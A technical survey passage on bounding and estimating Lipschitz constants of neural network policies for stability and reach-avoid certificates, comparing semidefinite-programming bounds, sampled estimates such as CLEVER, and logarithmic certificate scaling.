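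LipSDP overestimates in this example because it lets each unit's slope independently take any value between 0 and 1, although one of these units is always off when the other is on. It also ignores the biases, which do not appear in the matrix condition. For the earlier network with 50 units of output weight 1 and 50 of output weight −1, LipSDP lowers the bound from 100 to 50, which is exact if the two groups have different biases. If all the biases are equal, the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but LipSDP still gives 50. Kuang and colleagues conclude that the excess can grow in proportion to the width of each layer and therefore exponentially with depth.

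Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) report more favourable results for a control example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. They study networks with an internal memory that predict the levels in a system of water tanks. They write out a sequence of N time steps as a feed-forward network with N layers, and treat the initial memory as an additional input because an error there also affects the prediction. For short sequences, their SDP bound was about 1% above the largest sensitivity they could find by sampling and active search, and for long sequences about 30%. The search can only underestimate the true constant, so the bound exceeded the true constant by at most these percentages. Adding known limits on the inputs tightened the bound only slightly.

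The advantage of an SDP over simpler methods also depends on how the network was trained. Kuang and colleagues report that for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, a common choice for policies, the gap between the SDP bounds and a well-rescaled product of layer norms "all but vanishes". The rescaled product is therefore worth trying first.

### Larger networks

Fazlyab and colleagues measured solution times on a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 units, 28 seconds with 1,000 and 735 seconds with 3,000, so six times as many units took about 140 times as long. LipSDP-Layer was only about a third faster at the largest size. A policy with 64 hidden units is far too small for this growth to matter, but a policy that controls a robot from camera images may be large enough.

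For deep networks, LipSDP can be applied to blocks of a few layers at a time, and the bounds for the blocks are then multiplied. With blocks of five layers, bounding a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the bounds reintroduces the weakness of the layer product at every boundary between blocks.

Other methods avoid this loss by using the structure of the matrix. Each layer directly affects only the next, so most entries of the large matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to replace the single large matrix constraint with several small ones. For a policy with two inputs and three hidden layers of 128 units, if the multipliers are diagonal, matrices of 130, 256 and 256 rows can replace the full 386-row matrix without changing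 the bound. The paper also allows non-zero entries of T in a band around the diagonal. The error returns if these entries couple pairs of units in the way that Pauli and colleagues showed to be invalid, so a certificate should use only diagonal multipliers.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, go through the network one layer at a time. If T_k now denotes the multipliers of layer k divided by ρ, the whole LipSDP condition reduces to a recursion:

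M₀ = I

M_k = 2T_k − T_k A_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ A_kᵀ T_k for each hidden layer k

L² = the largest eigenvalue of A_n M_{n−1}⁻¹ A_nᵀ

Each M_k must be positive definite. Kuang and colleagues explain the recursion using the quantity e_kᵀM_k e_k, where e_k is the change in the outputs of layer k. This quantity is a weighted squared length of e_k, and it never increases from one layer to the next. The resulting bound therefore doesn't multiply the layers' worst cases together, as the product of norms does.

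The recursion is exact for given multipliers, but ECLipsE chooses them layer by layer, without using any weight matrix beyond the next one. Its multipliers satisfy the LipSDP condition, so its bound cannot be lower than the best LipSDP-Neuron bound. Xu and Sivaranjani report some better bounds than those of existing methods, which is possible when the other method splits the network or uses fewer multipliers. The speedup reaches several thousand times for deep networks. A variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small SDPs with a formula that gives all units in a layer the same multiplier, 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ A_kᵀ.

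*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, by Syed and Hu (2025), proves that diagonal multipliers give a valid Lipschitz constant whenever they keep every M_k positive definite, so many formulas for the multipliers are possible. One multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast choice by a number c between 0 and 2. Another, ECLipsE-GC, sets each unit's multiplier to c divided by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in its row of A_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ A_kᵀ, which takes less computation than an eigenvalue. The small example shows how much these choices can help.

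| Method | 2-norm bound for the example |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 9.62 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 6.94 |
| Averaged activation operators | 5.93 |
| LipSDP-Layer, or ECLipsE-Fast rescaled with c = 1.7 | 5.68 |
| ECLipsE-GC, c = 1 | 5.18 |
| ECLipsE-GC, c = 1.65 | 4.36 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 4.12 |
| Exact constant | 4.12 |

In Syed and Hu's experiments, the gains were smaller. On four networks trained on handwritten digits, with 100 to 400 units per layer, their best formula lowered the ECLipsE-Fast bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, ECLipsE-GC lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64. No single formula or value of c was always best. Rescaling ECLipsE-Fast with c = 1.3 improved the bounds on the trained networks but worsened them on the deep random ones. Since every result is a valid bound, a program can try many formulas and values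 of c and keep the smallest bound.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends the recursion to networks in which each unit has its own slope limits. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) prove that narrower limits never worsen the LipSDP bound, and they narrow the limits by restricting the states to a ball. At each layer, the method bounds the range of every unit's input as the state varies over the ball, derives the possible slopes from this range, and passes the result to the next layer. The amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the depth.

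For the example network and a ball of radius 0.5 around the state (−1, 0), the first unit's input stays below −1.9 and the second's stays above 0.29. This fixes their slopes at 0 and 1, respectively, so the local constant is √8 ≈ 2.83 instead of 4.12.

The slope limits should come from the paper's general definition, the smallest and largest slope on the interval, rather than from its printed formula for tanh. The formula uses the slope at the endpoint closer to zero as the upper limit. If a unit's input can range from −2 to 2, this gives 0.07, but tanh has slope 1 at zero. A program that uses the formula could therefore return a Lipschitz constant that is far too small.

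Networks with other kinds of layers need different inequalities. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) treats the layers as the time steps of a dynamical system and derives a separate matrix condition for each layer type, including the convolutional and pooling layers that a policy with camera input would typically use.

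Better solvers are another way to handle large networks. Standard SDP solvers need a lot of memory because they work with large systems of equations. First-order solvers use only gradients or other steps that need little computation, and Syed and Hu mention a reformulation of LipSDP by Wang and colleagues (2024) that suits these solvers. They can handle larger problems but usually need many iterations to become accurate, and the remaining error matters in a safety proof.

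### What solver tolerance means for a proof

An SDP solver stops when its solution violates the constraints by less than a chosen tolerance. Because the solver minimizes ρ, the optimal solution lies on the boundary of what the matrix condition allows, so a small numerical error can make the computed solution violate it. In the example with T = diag(1, 6.8), the condition holds at ρ = 17 and fails at every smaller value. At ρ = 16.999 the matrix has an eigenvalue of about −0.001, and a solver with a tolerance of 0.001 might accept it. The reported constant would then be 4.12298, which is not an upper bound because it is below the true 4.12311, although the difference is negligible in practice.

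We can repair the result without trusting the solver. Set any negative multipliers to zero and compute the largest eigenvalue ε of M(ρ, T). If ε is positive, the derivation above still gives

‖A₂e‖² ≤ ρ‖δ‖² + ε(‖δ‖² + ‖e‖²)

Because ‖e‖ is at most ‖A₁‖ ‖δ‖, a valid constant for one hidden layer is

L = √(ρ + ε(1 + ‖A₁‖²))

With more layers, the bracket also contains the products of the squared norms up to each layer. The correction is negligible for shallow networks but can be large for deep ones. With ten hidden layers of norm 4 and ε = 10⁻⁹, it adds about 1,200 to L².

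A better repair is to run the recursion on the solver's multipliers, confirm that every matrix M_k is positive definite, and compute L from the last line. By Syed and Hu's theorem, any multipliers that pass this check prove a bound, however inaccurately the solver found them. Solver error can then make the bound a little larger than necessary but not too small. ECLipsE already computes its final bound this way. In their experiment with ECLipsE, Kuang and colleagues ran the first-order solver SCS with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and up to 200,000 iterations per SDP, which helps keep the bound tight.

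The recursion still involves rounding errors. For a small, well-scaled policy, these are many orders of magnitude smaller than the margins in a grid check, and rounding L up in the third decimal place usually more than covers them. A strict proof must also account for these errors, either with interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error of every operation, or with exact fractions. The hand calculation above is strict in this sense because 17, 6.8 and the network's weights are all exact.

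### Repeating the computation after each policy update

A LipSDP bound applies to one set of weights. If the robot retrains its policy on new data, the old L_π may not hold for the new network, so the engineer has to compute another bound before running the grid check. This is practical if the policy changes a few times a day, but in a training loop with 10,000 updates, an SDP that takes one second would add almost three hours. Pauli and colleagues accept this kind of overhead in their training method, which solves an SDP in every iteration.

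Reusing the old multipliers is often enough. They are no longer optimal, but the recursion can be used to check whether they still prove a bound and to compute its size, with only a few matrix operations per layer. For example, if training changes the first weight of the example network from 4 to 4.2, using the old multipliers diag(1, 6.8) in the new matrix condition gives a valid constant of 4.323, compared with the exact constant of 4.317. A program can update the bound this way after every training step and solve a new SDP only when the bound becomes noticeably loose or one of the matrices is no longer positive definite.

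## Estimates from sampled data and gradients

The methods in the previous two sections require a network's weights, so they cannot bound a system that is known only through measurements. Semidefinite programs are also impractical for very large networks. In both cases, engineers often estimate the Lipschitz constant by evaluating the function at many points. This is quick, but samples alone do not provide the upper bound that the grid check needs.

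### Observed slopes and sampled gradients

If the measurements are exact, the largest slope between sampled points is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The largest gradient norm in a sample is also only a lower bound, since the sample may miss the steepest point. Both estimates can therefore be too low, which can make a certificate that relies on them false.

Estimating the Lipschitz constant from slopes between pairs of samples also takes far more data than estimating it from gradients. For a twice differentiable function with q inputs, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, prove a bound on the number of samples that grows like 1/δ^(2q−1), where δ is the relative error of the largest slope. With four inputs, halving the error multiplies this bound by 128. A slope comes close to the true constant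 only if its two samples lie near the steepest point and on opposite sides of it, roughly along the gradient. A gradient sample only has to land near the steepest point, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

Backpropagation gives a network's gradient at any state. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues sample these gradients adaptively in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025). Their algorithm divides the domain into regions and draws the next point from the region with the highest score, which is the largest gradient seen there plus a bonus for uncertainty. Within 60 seconds, it handled networks with 11 hidden layers of 64 units, compared with 9 layers for LipSDP and 3 for the exact solver LipMIP.

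They state that the result is always a lower bound, but also that it improves on LipSDP, whose bound for a digit classifier was at least 356% higher. The exact constant of that network is unknown, so part of the gap may exist because the sampled estimate is too low. A lower bound cannot replace an upper bound in a proof, but it can show how much room there is to tighten one. If LipSDP gives an upper bound of 4.2 and sampling finds a gradient of 4.1, there is no point in looking for a better bound. If sampling finds only 1, an exact solver may be worth the time.

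### Measurement noise

With noisy measurements, the slope between two samples can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. If each measured output can be wrong by up to E, the slope between two inputs at distance d can be wrong by up to 2E/d. For E = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the error can reach 20. More data makes this worse because the closest pairs of inputs get closer together. Knuth and colleagues point out that two measurements at the same input with different outputs give an infinite slope.

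For measurements y_i and y_j at the points z_i and z_j, the usual correction subtracts the largest possible effect of the noise:

(|y_i − y_j| − 2E) / ‖z_i − z_j‖

The maximum of this expression is the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with the data. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) proves that an estimator of this type converges to the true constant as data accumulate. If the inputs are also uncertain by up to D, we add 2D to the denominator, as *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) does for noise in both inputs and outputs. These corrections make the estimate a lower bound again.

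*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) finds the same limitation for random noise. Unless the data include every possible input, they can give only a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true constant with probability at most α. The paper suggests raising α to make an overestimate more likely. However, α is only an upper limit on the probability of an overestimate, so no choice of α guarantees that the bound is high enough.

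### A steep region that every sample misses

Consider a system with four state variables between −0.5 and 0.5 and the known dynamics

x' = 0.1 (x₁ + u, x₂, x₃, x₄)

Let v(x) be the largest |x_i|, and let the policy be

π(x) = 100 ReLU(0.05 − max_i |x_i − 0.375|)

The policy is zero except in a cube of side 0.1, where it rises with slope 100 to a peak of 5. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

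The cube fills 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 of the box. The probability that 10,000 uniform samples all miss it is 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37. In that case every sampled gradient is zero, and the engineer sets L_π = 0.

In the 1-norm, L_v = 1 and L_f = 0.1, so the estimated L_Δv is 0.1 × (0 + 1) + 1 = 1.1. A grid with eight points per axis has 4,096 points and τ = 0.25, so the required margin is 0.275. The cube extends from 0.325 to 0.425, between the neighboring grid coordinates 0.3125 and 0.4375, so it contains no grid points. At every grid point, v therefore falls by 0.9 v(x), which exceeds the margin wherever v(x) is at least 0.3125. If the engineer knows that the states with v(x) ≤ 0.25 are safe, the check appears to certify the whole box.

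At the centre of the cube, however, the next value of x₁ is 0.1 × (0.375 + 5) = 0.5375, so v rises from 0.375 to 0.5375 and the system leaves the box. With the true L_π = 100, L_Δv is 11.1 and the margin is 2.8, so the check would have failed everywhere. Any valid bound computed from the weights would have prevented the false certificate.

Reducing the probability of missing the cube to 1% takes about 46,000 samples, but an engineer must know the cube's size to calculate this. A cube with the same side length in six dimensions takes 4.6 million. Slopes between samples do worse, even when one sample hits the cube, because that sample's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.11 away, where the policy is zero. The policy's average height in the cube is 1, so the observed slope would be around 9 instead of 100.

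Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor does not help either when the estimate is zero, since the result is still zero. Hansen, Jaumard and Lu (1992), in *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization*, studied this practice in algorithms that search for a function's optimum, and constructed functions of one variable for which the search misses the optimum however large the factor.

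Adaptive sampling can even make it more likely that a small steep spot is missed. In the algorithm of Nazarov and colleagues, the bonus for uncertainty is proportional to the spread of the gradients sampled so far in a region. If the first 11 gradients in a region are equal, the bonus is zero, and the algorithm instead samples regions where the gradient is larger or varies. This can easily happen in a region that contains a small steep spot, because a ReLU network has a constant gradient on each of its linear pieces.

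### Extreme-value estimates and the dispute over CLEVER

Extreme-value theory offers a way to extrapolate beyond the largest sample. It describes the maximum of many independent random numbers. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution, there are only three possible types. One of them, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end. The estimate works as follows:

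1. Draw a batch of random points and record the largest slope or gradient norm.
2. Repeat this for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant.

*Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function* (Wood and Zhang, 1996) introduced the approach for slopes of functions of one variable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to gradients of image classifiers and called the result CLEVER. The method takes 500 batches of 1,024 gradients around an image. Let g be the network's score for the predicted class minus its score for another class, and let L be the local Lipschitz constant of this difference. No change to the image smaller than g / L can make the other class win. CLEVER reports g divided by its estimate of L. Underestimating L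 therefore makes the network look too robust, just as it makes a grid point appear to cover too many states.

Unlike the largest sampled gradient, the fitted value can exceed the true constant, but it can also fall short. For a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, Wood and Zhang's method gave an average safe distance of 9.9, although an attack changed the classification at an average distance of 2.4. CLEVER gave 1.3. For the larger Inception-v3 network, CLEVER's safe distance exceeded that of a successful attack for up to 25% of images. In each of these cases the fitted value was certainly too small, because the attack's success requires a steeper slope. For two other large networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Attacks do not find every weakness, so the true rates may be higher.

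Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the recorded maxima with the fitted distribution, and the fit passed for nearly all images. Passing shows only that the recorded maxima look like a reverse Weibull sample. In the missed-cube example, if the policy also had a gentle smooth term, the distribution could fit the gentle slopes well and the test would not detect the spike.

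Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made a similar objection, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." In his example, a network first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The output is constant between jumps, so almost every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Since CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz function, Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a sample is to land on one. He added that numerical rounding errors can also make gradients vanish without any warning to the user.

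Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is intended for designers who know how their network processes its input. A designer who knows about the staircase can treat it as the identity when computing gradients, since rounding hardly changes the image. In a test on a 121-layer network with coarser colours or compressed images, this prevented the scores from rising artificially. For one choice of target class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with coarser colours and to 0.115 with compressed images.

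The reply deals with staircases the designer knows about, but it does not answer the wider objection. The spike in the missed-cube policy does not come from a special layer that could be replaced, and random sampling can still miss it even with full access to the weights. Replacing the staircase would also be wrong in a stability proof, because the proof has to cover the inputs the real policy applies, including its jumps.

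### Learned dynamics and archived data

Knuth and colleagues use extreme-value estimates to plan robot motions with a neural network model of the dynamics. As in their one-dimensional example from the first section, they use a Lipschitz constant of the model's error to calculate a bound ε on the error in a trusted region near the training data. The planner keeps the robot in this region and at least ε from obstacles.

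The method adds a margin of 1.96 standard errors to the fitted upper end, so the estimate exceeds the true constant with a stated probability of 97.5%. It needs three constants, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model, so the probability that all three estimates exceed their true values is 0.975³ ≈ 93%. Because the constants do not change over time, correct estimates remain valid at every later step, not just for one trajectory.

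| System | Samples for the estimate | Fitted constant | Added margin | ε | Largest tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional example | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.215 | 0.199 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Robot arm | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.107 |

All tracking errors stayed below ε in simulation. A planner that used the learned model without the trusted region often failed, with an average error of about 10 for the quadrotor. The comparison is good evidence that staying near the data helps, but weaker evidence for the estimated Lipschitz constants, because the planned paths were not chosen to reach the state where the model's error is largest.

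The 97.5% also depends on the assumption that the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which the data cannot confirm. The paper notes that the probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the fit if the maxima do follow that distribution, not the chance that the samples missed a steep region. In the first arm experiment, 275 samples in a space of seven joint angles and seven controls produced a margin of only about 1%.

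Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from archived data, which avoids new and possibly unsafe experiments. They compute the slopes between all pairs of data points and smooth the histogram of these slopes with a kernel density estimate. Their estimate of the constant is the largest slope at which the density exceeds a small threshold. They then use this estimate in a semidefinite program to design an initial stabilizing controller.

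On five test functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples, every estimate in 100 runs was above the true constant. For x − x³/3 on the interval from −1 to 1, where the true constant is 1, the average estimate was 1.018 with 100 samples and 1.005 with 500. The largest average excess for any function was about 15%.

These results do not establish the high-probability guarantee in the paper's abstract. The theorem about sample size shows that the largest raw slope approaches the true constant from below. Smoothing raises the estimate above that slope by spreading the density beyond it, but the increase depends on the smoothing width and the threshold, not on any steeper slopes missing from the data. The paper also assumes that the region spanned by the data contains the steepest part of the dynamics, which may well be false for archived data from a cautious controller. The paper proves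 that the controller is safe if the estimate is too high and notes that the proof fails if it is too low.

### What would justify an estimate

A known limit on curvature turns sampled gradients into a proof. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, and every state is within r of a sample, then

L ≤ (largest sampled gradient norm) + M r

If the largest sampled gradient is 3, the curvature is at most M = 10, and every point in the domain is within r = 0.05 of a sample, the Lipschitz constant is at most 3.5. This curvature limit would rule out the spike in the missed-cube example, since a smooth function whose slope rises from 0 to 100 within a distance of 0.05 needs a curvature of at least 2,000. The samples have to cover the domain. The points of a certification grid do, but random points may not.

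ReLU networks have no such M because their gradients jump. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, output weights a_i and input weight vectors w_i, we can take M = 0.77 Σ |a_i| ‖w_i‖² in the 2-norm. The value of M must be proven. Weng and colleagues also derive a version of CLEVER that uses curvature, but they estimate the largest curvature by sampling, so the same gap remains, now for the second derivative instead of the first.

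Without a curvature limit, a probability statement needs another assumption about the function, such as the reverse Weibull fit or the Gaussian process priors discussed earlier. The engineer must justify that assumption for their system.

With almost no assumptions, random sampling can bound the fraction of the domain that is steeper than the largest sampled gradient. After N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) independent gradient samples, that fraction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 samples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.0003. The missed cube is consistent with this bound because it fills only 0.0001 of the box. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* applies the same formula to pairs of data points and concludes that the estimate is close to the true constant. That does not follow, because the formula limits the fraction of pairs with steeper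 slopes, not how much steeper they are.

An engineer who accepts this kind of statement can skip the Lipschitz constant and sample the decrease condition directly. Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues do this for a neural Lyapunov function in *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019). They sample states between two level sets to check that v decreases, then sample states in the inner level set to check that the system cannot jump out of the outer one. The second test avoids the problem near the equilibrium.

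The result bounds the fraction of states that violate the condition, but a trajectory does not visit states uniformly at random and may lead directly to the violating ones. The calculation also requires independent samples, and Gallieri and colleagues acknowledge that their code breaks this assumption by using the same draw of the model error for all states.

### A neural certificate for railway power supply

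*Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis* (Liu, Zheng and Lu, 2026) uses estimated Lipschitz constants in a Lyapunov certificate for an electric railway. Several substations feed the same overhead line, and their voltages must return to the right phase angles after a short circuit. The state consists of the angle deviations of three, four or five substations. The dynamics f are known, and the Lyapunov function V is a tanh network.

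The system runs in continuous time, so V's rate of change, ∇V(x) · f(x), must be negative. Liu and colleagues check that this rate is below −L_V (1 + L_f) h at each point of a mesh, where h is the largest distance from any state to the nearest mesh point. They say this proves stability throughout the region, without the slow solver that earlier methods use to search the continuous region for violations.

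Neither the estimate of L_f nor that of L_V is a guaranteed upper bound. The estimate of L_f is the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f, at the equilibrium only. For the function x³ from the first section, this would give 0, although the Lipschitz constant between −0.9 and 0.9 is 2.43. The estimate of L_V is the largest gradient norm of V at the mesh points, which can miss steeper points between them.

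The paper's proof assumes that L_V (1 + L_f) bounds the variation of the rate. This formula resembles the discrete-time constant L_v (L_cl + 1) but is wrong for continuous time, so even exact values would not repair the proof. A valid constant, as in the pendulum notebook, is L_V L_f + F L_∇V, where F is the largest magnitude of f and L_∇V is the Lipschitz constant of ∇V.

A one-dimensional example shows that the assumption can fail. Let f(x) = −x on the interval from 0.4 to 1, with mesh points 0.2 apart, so that h = 0.1. Let V have slope 0.25 + 0.75 cos(10πx), which is 1 at every mesh point and −0.5 halfway between them. Then L_V and L_f are both exactly 1, and the threshold is −0.2. The rate at the mesh points is between −1 and −0.4, so every mesh point passes. But at x = 0.5 the rate is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so V increases there.

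The theorem also gives a negative rate in the entire region, although the rate is zero at the equilibrium. As in the discrete-time check, at least one mesh point near the equilibrium would fail with a valid constant. So if every mesh point passed, as the paper's criterion requires, the constant was too small. The paper does not describe excluding a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues report that the method took 22 seconds for three substations, 295 for four and 2,361 for five. The solver-based method took 72 and 3,664 seconds for the two smaller systems and failed on the largest after more than 13 hours. The new method also found larger regions of attraction, for example 53% of the domain instead of 46% for four substations. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real controllers to a simulated power network, the system recovered from all six simulated faults. These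 tests support the result for six starting states but do not show that every state in the region recovers, which the slower solver proves when it succeeds.

The check can be made valid because the dynamics and the network's weights are known. The dynamics consist of linear terms and sines and cosines of angle differences, so L_f and F are easy to bound by hand. The weights give upper bounds on L_V and L_∇V. The resulting constant may require a much finer mesh. The paper reports neither its mesh spacing nor its estimated constants, so a reader cannot tell how much of the speed advantage would remain.

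## Experiments that change the Lipschitz bound or the certificate's scale

A smaller Lipschitz bound lowers the required margin, but only an experiment can show how much more an engineer can then certify. Badings and colleagues, who developed the combined bound from weighted norms and averaged activations, come closest to a controlled test. They run the same verification procedure with and without this bound, and with and without a change in the certificate's scale.

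### A certificate for systems with random disturbances

The systems in the test have known dynamics and random noise ω, so that x' = f(x, π(x), ω). From every initial state, the policy must reach a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least ρ. The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, which Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*. It is a function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

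- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1−ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V(x) < 1/(1−ρ), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

This certificate is a stochastic analogue of the stability certificate. V may rise in a single step as long as it falls on average, and the certificate establishes a probability of reaching the target rather than convergence to an equilibrium.

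The proof follows a trajectory until it either reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1−ρ). One of these must happen eventually, because V falls by at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero. The expected value of V at that moment is at most its initial value, which is at most 1. For ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 10, so V reaches it with probability at most 0.1. Otherwise, the system reaches the target without entering the unsafe set.

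The grid check again needs a margin. At each grid point y, it requires

E[V(f(y, π(y), ω))] < V_LB(y) − Kτ, with K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1)

E is the average over the noise, and V_LB(y) is a guaranteed lower bound on V over the cell around y. K is the same product as in the stability check. Žikelić and colleagues use K + L_V, which equals L_Δv. Badings and colleagues drop the L_V term because V_LB already accounts for the variation of V within the cell, usually more tightly than L_V does.

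Their code also replaces L_f (L_π + 1) with L_x + L_u L_π, where L_x and L_u bound how fast the next state changes with the state and with the control input. For their pendulum, L_x is 1.79 and L_u is 8.4. With L_π = 0.7, this gives 7.7 instead of 14.3, which nearly halves the margin. Every version in the test uses this refinement, so it does not explain the differences between them.

### How the task forces a large constant

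V is at most 1 at an initial state and at least 1/(1−ρ) at an unsafe state. If the closest such pair is a distance d apart, then

L_V ≥ (1/(1−ρ) − 1) / d

For ρ = 0.9999 and d = 0.5, L_V is at least 19,998, regardless of how the network is trained or bounded.

The difficulty is the range of V. A global constant applies the slope needed near the unsafe states everywhere, including at initial states, where V is at most 1 and so can fall by at most 1. Kτ must therefore be below 1 at any initial state outside the target. If L_f (L_π + 1) is 6, as in the earlier example, K is at least 120,000, so τ must be below 0.0000083. A uniform grid this fine on a square from −1 to 1 has 58 billion points. Multiplying V by a small constant would not allow a coarser grid, because the decrease would shrink along with the margin.

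Trained networks come close to the forced minimum. *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same work, used only this plain certificate. For a linear system with d = 1.15 and ρ = 0.99995, the minimum is about 17,390. The paper's fast method gave an average bound of 24,607 for certificates with three hidden layers, and the true constants, checked with the solver LipBaB, averaged at least 19,909. A perfect bound would therefore have lowered K by at most 19%.

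The first version reduces the margin where V is small. The last activation of V is the softplus log(1 + eᵃ), whose slope is 1 − e^(−V), so the margin can be multiplied by this factor. At V = 0.1 the margin shrinks to about a tenth of its original size, but at V = 5 it shrinks by less than 1%.

### Taking the logarithm

The later version extends this idea to every scale by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. If V now denotes the logarithm, it must be at most 0 at initial states and at least log(1/(1−ρ)) at unsafe states. The forced minimum drops to

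L_V ≥ log(1/(1−ρ)) / d

which is 18.4 for ρ = 0.9999 and d = 0.5, about a thousandth of the earlier value. The grid check becomes

log E[exp V(f(y, π(y), ω))] < V_LB(y) − Kτ

For any fixed noise value, moving from y to another state in its cell raises V at the next state by at most Kτ, so it multiplies exp V by at most e^(Kτ). This bound is the same for every noise value, so it factors out of the average, and the term −Kτ cancels it. The plain certificate exp V must therefore fall by a fixed proportion instead of a fixed amount. With Kτ = 0.02, exp V must fall by about 2%, whether its value is 1 or 10,000.

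The paper illustrates the difference for ρ = 0.9999 and V_LB = 5. It prints K' = 20, but its results require K = 20 and τ = 0.001. The plain certificate equals e⁵ ≈ 148.4, and the logarithmic check requires the expected next value to be below 145.5. A check with a global constant for exp V would have to use 10,000 × 20 = 200,000, which gives a margin of 200. The expected next value would then have to be below −51.6, which is impossible because exp V is never negative. Obtaining the limit of 145.5 with the global constant would require τ = 0.000015, and so a grid more than 60 times finer in each direction.

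The logarithm reduces the loss between grid points and gives the network a smaller range of values to learn. At ρ = 0.999999, a plain certificate must reach one million, while the trained logarithmic certificates stay between −20 and 75. The logarithm does not make any new task provable in principle, because a positive function satisfies the exact plain conditions exactly when its logarithm satisfies the logarithmic conditions.

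The table compares the forced minimum with the constants of the trained logarithmic certificates for ρ = 0.999999. The "hard" linear system has the same dynamics as the ordinary one, but its unsafe states lie between the initial states and the target.

| System | d | Minimum L_V, plain | Minimum L_V, logarithmic | Fast bound on trained L_V | Range of true L_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.15 | 870,000 | 12 | 84 | 15 to 84 |
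| Hard linear | 0.4 | 2.5 million | 35 | 545 | 92 to 421 |
| Pendulum | 0.3 | 3.3 million | 46 | 120 | 67 to 81 |

The last two columns are averages over the trained networks, and the range combines results from the fast method and LipBaB. The task accounted for most of the constant with the plain certificate, but with the logarithm, the minimum constant the task requires is small enough that the quality of the bound matters again. On the hard linear system, the fast bound is between 1.3 and 6 times the true constant.

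### Results in two dimensions

Badings and colleagues compare four versions of their procedure. The baseline uses a plain certificate and the ordinary product of layer norms. The others add the tighter bounds, the logarithm, or both. In each version, a learner trains the certificate and adjusts the policy, and a verifier runs the grid check, refines cells that might still pass, and returns the states that fail. The certificate and policy networks each have three hidden layers of 128 units. Each version ran with 10 random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes. A setting counts as failed if three or more seeds ran out of time.

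The table gives average run times in seconds, with a dash for failure.

| System and version | ρ = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, baseline | 721 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pendulum, tighter bounds | 108 | 191 | – | – | – | – |
| Pendulum, logarithm | 226 | 229 | 235 | 216 | 239 | 218 |
| Pendulum, both | 77 | 71 | 72 | 85 | 107 | 137 |
| Hard linear, baseline | – | – | – | – | – | – |
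| Hard linear, tighter bounds | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hard linear, logarithm | 283 | 386 | 497 | 668 | – | – |
| Hard linear, both | 103 | 109 | 109 | 110 | 138 | 175 |

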